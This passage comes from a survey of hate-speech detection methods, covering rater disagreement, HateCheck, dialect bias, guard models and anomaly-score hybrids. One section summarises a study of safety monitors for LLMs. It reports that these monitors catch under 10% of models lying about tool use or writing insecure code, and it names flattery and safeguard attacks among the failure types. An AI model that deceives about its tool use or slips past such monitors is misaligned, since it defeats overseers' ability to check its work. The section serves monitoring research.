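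Chance could explain much of this, because an average of five ratings is imprecise. With a standard deviation of one point in each comment's ratings, more than a tenth of comments would show a gap that large even if the groups had identical views. Comparing two random halves of the same group would show how much disagreement is due to chance.

Some of the disagreements look like differences in perspective. One writer remarked sarcastically that a man wasn't brown enough for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters found the comment toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. Another writer stressed that a killer was black and his victims white, and the two groups split the other way. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the largest gaps between the groups' average ratings, so they aren't typical. But 71% of the comments with large gaps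 mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no gap.

The disagreements went in both directions, so the groups called comments toxic at similar overall rates. A developer couldn't reconcile the groups by moving a detector's threshold to flag more or fewer comments, because they disagreed about which comments to flag.

Raters' beliefs may affect how they judge hateful text more than their identity does. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against black people without swear words. The raters also answered a questionnaire that measured resentment towards racial minorities and denial of racial inequality. The higher people scored on it, the less racist they found the five posts, with a correlation of −0.57. This measure therefore accounts for about a third of the variation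 between raters. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, and both groups found them offensive, with average offensiveness scores of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 respectively.

Raters from different countries seem to disagree too, although the size of the difference is uncertain. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,005 ratings from 484 volunteers on 300 examples from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. The correlation between a group's average ratings and the dataset's own labels was 0.70 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.39 for those who had lived longest in Latin America.

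The Latin American figure comes from only 65 ratings, about one for each example the group rated, while the English-speaking group supplied about 13 per example. At the English-speaking group's level of agreement, going from 13 ratings to one would lower the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.47 even without any cultural difference. The comparison between native and non-native English speakers is more reliable. Their correlations were 0.70 and 0.46, and the non-native speakers' fewer ratings and lower agreement would explain a drop only to about 0.55.

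Santy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the examples. Its labels correlated at 0.42 with native speakers' ratings and 0.36 with non-native speakers' ratings, so they matched neither group closely. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to give one answer where the two groups disagree.

### Small changes in wording that reverse the label

A detector can fail even when nearly everyone agrees about the labels. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote thousands of short sentences to test hate-speech classifiers. They chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen of the 29 tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and dehumanising comparisons. The other 11 cover harmless sentences made by slightly changing hateful ones, such as changing "I hate immigrants"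 to "I love immigrants".

Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on supervised classifiers. The table shows the share of sentences that three of these classifiers labelled correctly. The researchers trained the two BERT models on different collections of labelled tweets and tested Perspective in December 2020.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective |
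|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Rejection of a hateful idea | Harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |

The classifiers often responded to a word or phrase associated with hate and missed how it was used in the sentence. Perspective identified nearly all open hatred but misclassified 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die." The researchers suggest that more labeled training examples of this kind would probably help the classifiers learn how negation changes the meaning.

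More examples of acceptable text wouldn't help a one-class detector in the same way. To rank every pair correctly, it would need to score "I hate immigrants" as more unusual than "I love immigrants", and a threat as more unusual than a sentence rejecting it. The second is difficult because the rejection often contains most of the threat's words plus a few more. No one appears to have published results for an unsupervised detector on HateCheck.

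### Quoted slurs, reclaimed terms and polite contempt

Text that quotes a slur to condemn it contains the most unusual part of the original insult. One person Röttger and colleagues interviewed complained that moderation systems catch users who quote abuse to call out its author.

Compare "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" with "Immigrants are scum, and it's raining again today". Both have eight words, including the same three-word insult. Suppose that the insult's words have an average $-\log_{10}p$ of 4 and the other five words an average of 2. The score per word is then the same for both sentences:

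$$\frac{3\times 4+5\times 2}{8}=2.75.$$

The real probabilities would differ somewhat, but the hateful sentence need not be the less probable one. If the reference corpus has many remarks about the weather and no discussion of racism, the condemnation may well look more unusual than the hateful sentence.

Reclaimed terms are harder still to judge. Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a friendly term, so the same sentence can be hateful or harmless depending on who is speaking and to whom. Perspective misclassified every harmless use of three of the five reclaimed terms in HateCheck. Human raters also differ over such terms. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, with 173 raters and 571 posts, more conservative raters gave higher racism scores to posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur.

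This difficulty also depends on the language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases. Developers therefore can't expect a detector's rule for reclaimed slurs in English to work in other languages.

A polite sentence that demeans a group presents the opposite problem, because its wording is ordinary. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short texts to expose weaknesses in Perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 0.36, but gave 0.67 to a harmless remark that it was "so freaking crazy" that someone had surfed a 40-foot wave. An anomaly detector could easily make the same mistake, because a rule that bars people by race differs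 by only a few words from one that bars people under 18.

Piedras and colleagues tested more than half of their texts on Perspective before choosing them, so the results don't show how often it misses polite hate in ordinary use. They suspect that Perspective makes these errors because it is trained on majority opinion, which leaves out the views of raters who recognise subtler insults. That is possible, but the study's only human scores came from its three authors. If most independent raters also found the sentence about race toxic, Perspective's error would have some other cause.

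### The reference corpus as a norm

The developer of a one-class detector can avoid labelling hateful text but still has to decide which texts are acceptable. A word list is a common way to do this at scale. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, excludes any page containing a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined which varieties of English this filter removed. It estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because a model trained on tweets could mistake slang or swearing for dialect. But they suggest that a filter against offensive words can also remove a good deal of harmless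 writing by minorities.

If 2% of the original pages were in African American English and the rest in White-aligned English, the filter would reduce the 2% to about 1.2%. This alone would make the dialect only slightly more unusual. The larger effect is that the filter removes every page with a listed word, including pages that use the word in a joke between friends or quote it in a complaint about racism. A detector fitted on the remaining pages would have no examples of these harmless uses, and so no evidence that they are more normal than the hateful ones.

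A toxicity classifier can introduce a similar bias if a developer uses it to clean the corpus. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a labelled collection in which over 93% of mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A classifier trained on this collection might treat the word "Jewish" as a sign of toxicity and remove harmless pages about Jewish holidays. The one-class detector would then score such pages as unusual, even though its developer never gave it any labels.

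An unfiltered corpus wouldn't be neutral, because how often hate appears depends on where a developer collects text. Hartvigsen and colleagues list a collection of 9,916 items from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, 11.3% of which are labeled hateful. This is about 16 times the average share that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. A detector fitted on everything posted to the forum would treat much of its hate as normal, though few people would consider it acceptable.

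Choosing the corpus can also be an advantage, because a community can set its own norm through that choice without labelling any hate. For example, a forum for drag performers could fit a detector on its own posts, so that members' reclaimed terms would look normal. But the detector might then miss outsiders who use the same terms as insults.

Researchers also use human labels to evaluate the detector. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, that when training is unsupervised, bias from human labelling moves to the evaluation stage. If raters have wrongly labelled harmless posts in a minority dialect as toxic, a detector that flags the dialect will be scored as correct on those posts, and its AUROC could rise because its errors match the raters'.

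### Dialect and stereotypes in both kinds of detector

Supervised classifiers have a well-documented problem with dialect. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. They also cite a study in which Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

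Raters' judgements may be one cause of the bias against African American English. In the larger set of posts that Sap and colleagues used, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. But black and white raters in the first study didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, so recruiting more black raters might not remove the bias.

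Stereotypes about the groups a text mentions can also affect how people label it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 Americans to label 56 posts about eight social groups. Participants assigned about 3% more hate labels for each additional point of competence they attributed to a group on an eight-point scale. This effect is small, and it may be smaller for clear cases because the researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had disagreed.

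They then trained a BERT classifier on 27,665 labelled posts from the social network Gab, repeating the training 100 times on different parts of the data. On held-out posts, the classifiers mislabelled as hate every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", compared with 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Some group names occurred in very few posts, so the most extreme rates are unreliable. Across all the names, though, the classifiers produced more false positives and more false negatives on posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent.

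Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured these stereotypes using word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, checking how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence. This required no hate labels, so the stereotypes were already present in the statistics of ordinary text. An unsupervised detector that relies on embeddings could inherit them. It might score "a bisexual engineer" as more unusual than "a Buddhist engineer" just because of the contexts in which those words usually occur.

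No one appears to have measured whether supervised or unsupervised detectors treat minority dialects worse. Unsupervised detectors are a concern because Chen and colleagues' main detector often flagged unfamiliar harmless text before correction. That text wasn't in a minority dialect, but a dialect missing from the reference corpus could cause the same kind of benign shift. The developer could reduce the problem without hateful examples by adding harmless text in the dialect, but someone who understands the dialect would have to check that the text is harmless.

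A fair comparison would run both kinds of detector on harmless posts in several dialects, set their thresholds to give the same overall false-alarm rate, and report the rate for each dialect separately. Suppose 10% of the harmless posts are in African American English, and a detector flags 23% of those and 3% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 5%, but it is nearly eight times as likely to flag a harmless post in African American English as one in another dialect. Raters who know the dialect should decide which posts are harmless, because otherwise a detector could score well by repeating other raters' mistakes.

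### How far agreement on severe abuse helps

Defenders of a statistical account of hate can reply that these disputes concern borderline cases and that almost everyone condemns severe abuse. Agreement among raters on HateCheck supports this reply. Five trained raters labelled each sentence, and for 99.4% of sentences, at least four agreed with the intended label. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.93.

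However, Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences to have clear labels and left out types of text that people disagree about, including humour. Agreement is lower on text that was not written to have a clear label. Eighteen trained research assistants labelled the Gab posts that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23. A version of kappa that adjusts for the rarity of hate was 0.67. These two figures imply that pairs of raters agreed on about 84% of posts, compared with about 79% expected by chance. When one rater labelled a post hateful, a second did so only about a third of the time.

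Hartvigsen and colleagues found an intermediate level of agreement on ToxiGen. They asked three people to rate each of 792 statements, then sorted the ratings into toxic, ambiguous and non-toxic. All three agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. A detector that always gave the most common label for each statement would therefore match a randomly chosen rater about 83% of the time. This is high enough that disagreement between raters can't explain AUROCs close to 0.5 in tests on tweets.

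In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the specialised groups of raters differed from the control group more about threats than about toxicity in general, in relative terms. The odds that a control rater would call a comment a threat were 0.71 times those for an African American rater, whereas the two groups' odds of calling a comment toxic were nearly equal. The specialised groups' averages for threats differed from the control group's by a point or more for at most 0.5% of comments, but threats are rare, so the groups would agree on most comments because they contain no threat.

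When people agree on whether a text is hateful, a detector has a single right answer to find, but that answer may have little to do with how unusual the text is. Everyone can agree that "I hate immigrants" is hateful and "I love immigrants" is not, even if the two sentences are equally common. Agreement therefore helps a supervised classifier more directly, because consistent labels are easier to learn from. It helps a one-class detector only if the text people agree is abusive also differs from the reference corpus. A death threat may stand out among gardening questions, but it is less likely to stand out among summaries of crime novels.

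Researchers could use HateCheck to test directly whether clear cases of hate are also unusual. They could fit a detector on ordinary posts, score both sentences in each minimal pair, and count how often the hateful one gets the higher anomaly score. Guessing would give 50%. Because the raters agreed on nearly all of the labels, human disagreement would not easily explain a result close to 50%.

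## Supervised classifiers and hybrid methods on unfamiliar text

Even a supervised classifier trained on consistent labels may miss hate that differs from its training examples. The strongest argument for using an unsupervised detector is that it has no examples of hate that can go out of date. But supervised classifiers' lower accuracy on unfamiliar hate supports using an unsupervised detector only if that detector does better on the same text. No one appears to have compared the two on a new kind of hate mixed with harmless text from the same source.

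### The same classifier inside and outside its training source

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three collections of labelled posts and tested each classifier on all three. Measuring Hate Speech, the largest, covers many groups and degrees of severity. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, and the third comes from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront.

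The table gives AUROCs for BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, and Gemma 3 4B, a newer language model with four billion parameters. Each "other sources" column has two figures, one for each of the other collections used for training.

| Test set | BERT, same source | BERT, other sources | Gemma, same source | Gemma, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.666, 0.601 | 0.907 | 0.833, 0.766 |
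| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.707, 0.663 | 0.921 | 0.826, 0.826 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 | 0.797, 0.777 | 0.922 | 0.892, 0.887 |

The supervised classifiers did worse on text from a new source, with BERT's average score falling from 0.860 to 0.702 and Gemma's from 0.917 to 0.838. Gemma still did better on this text than the best unsupervised detectors did on tweets alone (0.738 and 0.636), and BERT's average was about the same as theirs. The comparison with the unsupervised detectors is rough because the tweets came from other collections.

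Gemma also performed much better when the wording changed slightly. After training on HateXplain, it had an AUROC of 0.934 on HateCheck, compared with 0.600 for BERT.

A larger model isn't always more reliable. After training on HateXplain, Mistral 24B, which has six times as many parameters as Gemma, scored 0.924 on that collection but only 0.670 on Stormfront and 0.524 on HateCheck. When Girón and colleagues trained it on Measuring Hate Speech instead, it scored 0.917 on Stormfront and 0.965 on HateCheck. A broad training collection may matter more than the size of the model.

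A new source can differ from the old one in platform, subject, targets, labelling rules and language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from that of the other differences. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on the English tweets in OLID and tested it on MLMA, a collection of hateful posts in English, French and Arabic. They took the drop in score between OLID and MLMA's English posts as the effect of changing the dataset, and any further drop on the French or Arabic posts as the effect of changing the language. The change of dataset had a much larger effect.

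Some of this effect may come from their use of macro-F1, which depends on how common each class is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of offensive posts and 80% of inoffensive ones. If two-thirds of the posts are inoffensive, roughly as in OLID's training data, its macro-F1 is about 0.78. If only 11.8% are inoffensive, as in MLMA's English test set, its macro-F1 drops to 0.68, even though its accuracy on each class hasn't changed. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the classes are, so the results of Girón and colleagues are better evidence that classifiers lose accuracy on new sources.

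### Kinds of hate missing from the training data

A more specific test is to train a classifier on some kinds of hate and test it on another. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that classifiers trained on harmful Polish posts in general did substantially worse on misogynistic posts than classifiers trained on misogyny. The task was learnable, since HerBERT, a Polish model, had an F1 of 0.728 for misogynistic posts and 0.792 for neutral ones after training on the misogyny dataset. HerBERT-Guard, which had already been trained on harmful language, reached 0.686 on the same dataset.

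Classifiers also have trouble with hate that contains no obvious insults. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that BanglaBERT, a model for Bengali, did well on standard tests but much worse on implicit hate that used sarcasm or emojis. One possible reason, cited in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), is that embeddings separate explicit hate from harmless text well but place implicit hate among harmless text.

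Unsupervised detectors that work on embeddings would have this problem too, so poor results on implicit hate are a weak argument for replacing supervised classifiers.

Shao and colleagues left hate about disability out of the training data for their method, which rewrites toxic text. The method uses two language models, one of them further trained on the other kinds of hate. While the other model rewrites a passage, the method suppresses words that are much more probable under the hate-trained model. The researchers then trained additional models on the rewritten text and measured how often those models produced toxic output, but they didn't test detection.

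Their results can't show how well a detector would find hate about disability. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, a supervised classifier that may itself miss subtle remarks about disabled people. They also instructed the rewriting model to remove toxicity, and it may have learned from its original training that such remarks are offensive.

*Harm is not Universal* (2026) tested detection of harm to disabled people more directly, using material that included images. General-purpose models, including the GPT-5 series, detected almost none of the harm, and specialised safety models also did badly. This suggests that current models can fail to recognise a whole category of harm, although the results may not carry over to text alone.

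### Replacing one label with ten questions

Girón and colleagues designed a method that should depend less on any one collection's definition of hate. It first asks an instruction-tuned language model ten yes-or-no questions about a text. These ask whether the text:

- targets a person or group for a protected characteristic
- is hostile or derogatory
- contains a slur
- dehumanises or vilifies the group
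- blames the group for social problems
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- encourages violence
- endorses the hateful message, as opposed to quoting or criticising it
- would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked.

The model answers each of the ten questions separately, using a short explanation and a few examples. A decision tree then classifies the post from these answers. The tree learns from labelled posts which combinations count as hate in a particular collection.

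For "Immigrants should not be allowed to have children", the model should answer yes to the questions about targeting a group and calling for discrimination, even though the sentence has no slur. For "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful", its answers should indicate that the writer doesn't endorse the insult. A decision tree can use that information to avoid flagging the sentence.

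Mistral 24B was more consistent across sources with the checklist than when Girón and colleagues trained it directly on the labels. On the three collections in the table, its average AUROC with the checklist fell from 0.869 with a tree trained on the same source to 0.840 with one trained on another. Direct training gave a higher average on the same source (0.923) but a lower one on a different source (0.764).

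Girón and colleagues compared the two methods on eight language models, using each of the three training collections. Direct training still had the higher average AUROC on collections the classifier hadn't learned from in 16 of the 24 comparisons, including all eight that used Measuring Hate Speech for training.

Relative AUROC, which the paper emphasises, makes the checklist look better than this. It divides the score on a new collection by the score on the training source, so a method can do well because its score on the training source is low. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist had an average relative AUROC of 108%, compared with 99% for direct training. But its actual AUROCs were 0.642 on the training source and 0.684 on other collections, compared with 0.894 and 0.851 for direct training.

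The main practical advantage of the checklist may be that operators can change its definition of hate by retraining the tree on new labels, which is almost instant and doesn't require changing the language model. But they still need those labels, and the model has to answer ten questions about every text.

### Guard models and written policies

A guard model is a language model that checks what people write to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. Its developer usually trains it on conversations labelled according to a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech. The model then classifies each new message as safe or harmful, often with the category of harm.

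Whether a text should be flagged can depend on the operator's rules. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that test collections and existing guards follow inconsistent safety policies. A guard's score therefore partly measures whether its developer and the people who labelled the test agree on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", so a strict operator can block controversial texts and a lenient one can allow them.

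Other guards read the operator's rules each time they check a text. The prompt in *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on guards that reason before they decide, includes a numbered list of policies, and the model checks the text against each one separately. An operator who wants to count attacks on political groups as hate can add a sentence to the list, without labelling any posts.

Developers still use labels to build such guards. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, created a dataset to train and test guards on policies that users write. They report that their guard was more accurate than fixed-category guards on traditional kinds of harm and competitive with leading reasoning models on user-written policies. But giving a written policy to a guard that wasn't built for one may have little effect. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard keeps its own fixed categories even when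 it receives a policy.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested general-purpose models on posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models Bluesky's label definitions, the reasons behind its rules, and detailed guidance, about 3,000 words in total. The table shows results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, some with images. Two of the authors judged each post independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

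| System | Share of flags that were correct | Share of unsafe posts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 with the policy | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 with the policy | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of the posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so correct flags in more than half of cases would be a good result for Gemini 3.5. With so few unsafe posts, however, one or two different verdicts could change the scores noticeably. The models flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

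Detailed guidance roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing a model earlier moderation decisions worked about as well as giving it the written policy. The best F1 with these examples was 0.59, but using them cost about three times as much with the leading commercial models.

Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one set of harms may therefore make a model less able to follow a different policy.

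These scores cover all kinds of harm, including pornography and self-harm, so they don't show how well the models find hate. Bluesky's human moderators apply its labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and their detailed rules aren't public. Majumdar and colleagues could give the models detailed rules only for the labels that an automated service applies, such as nudity, so a model checking for intolerance had less guidance.

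A written policy also leaves room for interpretation. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a post rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions.

Perspective API has some of the highest published scores for hate alone, in tests by Ganguly and colleagues that took their harmless text from other sources. Perspective is due to close, so operators who rely on it will soon need a replacement.

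### Training a detector on sample anomalies

Outlier exposure is a hybrid method that gives a detector examples of unusual text during training. The developer collects normal text and a set of sample anomalies, then trains the detector to tell them apart. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the detector gives to text $x$ being an anomaly, and the training data contain equal numbers of each kind, the ideal result satisfies

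$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{sample}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the text in the reference corpus, and the numerator is its probability among the sample anomalies. Outlier exposure supplies the numerator, which a one-class detector lacks. The detector can learn to find hate if the samples are hateful, but if they are recipes and computer code, it will learn to recognise those instead.

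Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had Llama 3 70B write the sample anomalies so that developers wouldn't have to collect them. For anomalies similar in style to the normal data, they gave it examples of the normal data and asked it to write something different. For maths problems and computer code, they had it write a few examples first, then used those as a guide for writing more. They discarded texts that were repetitive, low-quality, or much too long or short.

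They then trained Llama-2 13B to sort text into three classes. In the toxicity tests, the classes were non-toxic comments, toxic comments and out-of-distribution text. The normal data included both toxic and non-toxic news-site comments from Civil Comments. All of ToxiGen counted as out-of-distribution, including its harmless statements.

The table gives AUROCs for three of their tests. The "no anomalies" column shows the best of four scores based on a classifier trained only on the normal data, and the last column shows the detector's result when trained on real examples of the anomalies.

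| Normal text | Out-of-distribution text | No anomalies | Written anomalies | Real anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxic and non-toxic | ToxiGen, toxic and harmless | 0.687 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| Civil Comments, toxic and non-toxic | Sentences from film reviews | 0.823 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| BeaverTails, safe and unethical | BeaverTails, discrimination and hate | 0.590 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

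The score of 0.966 on ToxiGen is not a score for detecting hate. A detector could achieve it by recognising the style of machine-written statements about social groups, because it had to flag "many immigrants work hard" as well as an insult and accept a toxic comment from a news site. At the threshold that accepted 95% of Civil Comments, it mistook 12.7% of ToxiGen statements for familiar text. (Abbas and colleagues call this figure FPR95, but it is the share of anomalies missed.)

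The BeaverTails test is closer to detecting a new kind of hate, because its out-of-distribution text was about discrimination and hate speech and came from the same collection as the normal text. The normal text contained safe replies and another kind of harm, non-violent unethical behaviour. The AUROC of 0.744 shows that written anomalies can help a good deal, but that real examples of hate help more.

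Whoever writes the prompts still has to decide what the anomalies should look like. Abbas and colleagues used different prompts for different test datasets, so the anomalies were aimed at the kind of text the detector would be tested on. This is much easier than preparing a detector for an unknown kind of hate.

Developers can also use a language model to write hateful examples for training a supervised classifier. *PersonaHate* (2026) did this and reported an F1 of 89.8% on hate written by language models, but only 70.9% on the human-written posts in HateXplain. Although the two test sets also define hate differently, the gap suggests that success on machine-written hate may not carry over fully to human-written posts.

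### Adding an anomaly score to a guard

Another way to combine the two approaches is to keep a supervised guard and raise its score when a text is unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven kinds of failure excluded from the guard's training data. These included attacks on a model's safeguards, extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about the use of software tools, but none was hate speech.

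The guard gives a text a score $S_{\text{guard}}$, and an anomaly detector fitted on safe conversations gives it a score $S_{\text{OOD}}$. The combined score is

$$S=S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations caught. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations were flagged.

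Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 4. A new kind of attack with a guard score of 0 and an anomaly score of 90 gets a combined score of 4.5, so the system flags it even though the guard alone would not. But a harmless greeting in an unfamiliar language, with a guard score of −2 and an anomaly score of 140, gets 5, so the system flags it too.

The results for Gemma 2 9B show both effects. The last column shows how many harmless conversations each system flagged after Feng and colleagues translated them into Swahili, a language absent from the safe conversations used for fitting.

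| System | Familiar harm caught | Unfamiliar harm caught, average | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both anomaly scores | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The guard alone caught less than half as much unfamiliar harm as familiar harm, which supports the claim that supervised methods fail on new kinds of harm. The anomaly scores recovered only a small part of the loss. They helped most with attacks on safeguards, raising the share caught from 46.3% to 70.0%. For insecure code and lying about tools, every system in the table caught less than 10%.

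Feng and colleagues suggest that perplexity failed on lies about tools because only a few words were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them. The same could happen with hateful text, since a single demeaning remark in a long, polite message would barely change the average.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. A few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance is smaller along directions in which the reference texts vary more. For example, if 40,000 English texts have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and Swahili texts lie 100 units away, adding 20 Swahili texts raises the standard deviation to about 2.4. A new Swahili text's distance along that direction then falls from 100 to about 41.

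This change would also make harmful Swahili text look more normal. Feng and colleagues didn't test any such text, so it isn't clear how much of it the corrected detector would miss. The guard's false-alarm rate of 0.0% doesn't show that it could identify harmful Swahili text, since a guard that never flagged any Swahili would have the same rate.

### Choosing a method for familiar and unfamiliar text

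The best method depends on what is unfamiliar about the text. The table lists the best-supported method for each of four situations.

| Situation | Method | Labels or other input needed | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm on a known platform | Supervised classifier | Hateful and harmless posts from the platform | Misses implicit hate and flags people who quote abuse |
| New coded term | Policy-reading model, untested for this purpose | A written description of the term | Misses the term until someone describes it, then may flag ordinary uses |
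| New language | Supervised classifier with extra training | Labelled posts in the new language | Mistakes swearing for hate and may get worse in the original language |
| Unfamiliar harmless subject | Supervised classifier or guard without an anomaly score | No labels for the new subject | May also miss new kinds of harm |

Supervised classifiers have by far the best evidence for detecting known kinds of harm. They beat one-class detectors on the same embeddings in all three languages of the Kaunas study. The results of Girón and colleagues show that they work best on text from the same source as their training data.

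A new coded term is harder for every method to detect. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) warns that supervised classifiers can't keep up with new toxic terms. An unsupervised detector will also miss it when abusive users turn an existing word such as "neeps" into a slur. An invented word would look unusual, but so would a harmless new product name.

An operator who learns what "neeps" means could add it to a written policy the same day. The model would still have to distinguish the insult from remarks about turnips, and no published test appears to show how well it would do so. Someone also has to discover the term first. An anomaly detector might help moderators find invented words worth checking, but the moderators would have to decide which were hateful.

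Classifiers can be unreliable when applied to a new language without labelled examples in that language. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) describes performance across languages as uneven, and Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models misclassified taboo words in the new language as hate. They also cite research on five languages in which a small number of labelled examples gave good results and each additional example helped less.

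Those examples can make the classifier worse in its original language. Ren and colleagues reduced this loss by training on data from the old and new sources together. The classifier then lost 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points on the original English task and gained 8.1 to 42.6 points on the multilingual data. An unsupervised detector needs only harmless text in the new language, but none of the multilingual tests shows that it can then separate hateful text from harmless text in that language.

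Anomaly scores are most clearly worse than supervised guards on harmless text about unfamiliar subjects, which the uncorrected detector of Chen and colleagues often wrongly flagged. A supervised guard can avoid this error because it scores text on features that were associated with harm in its training data.
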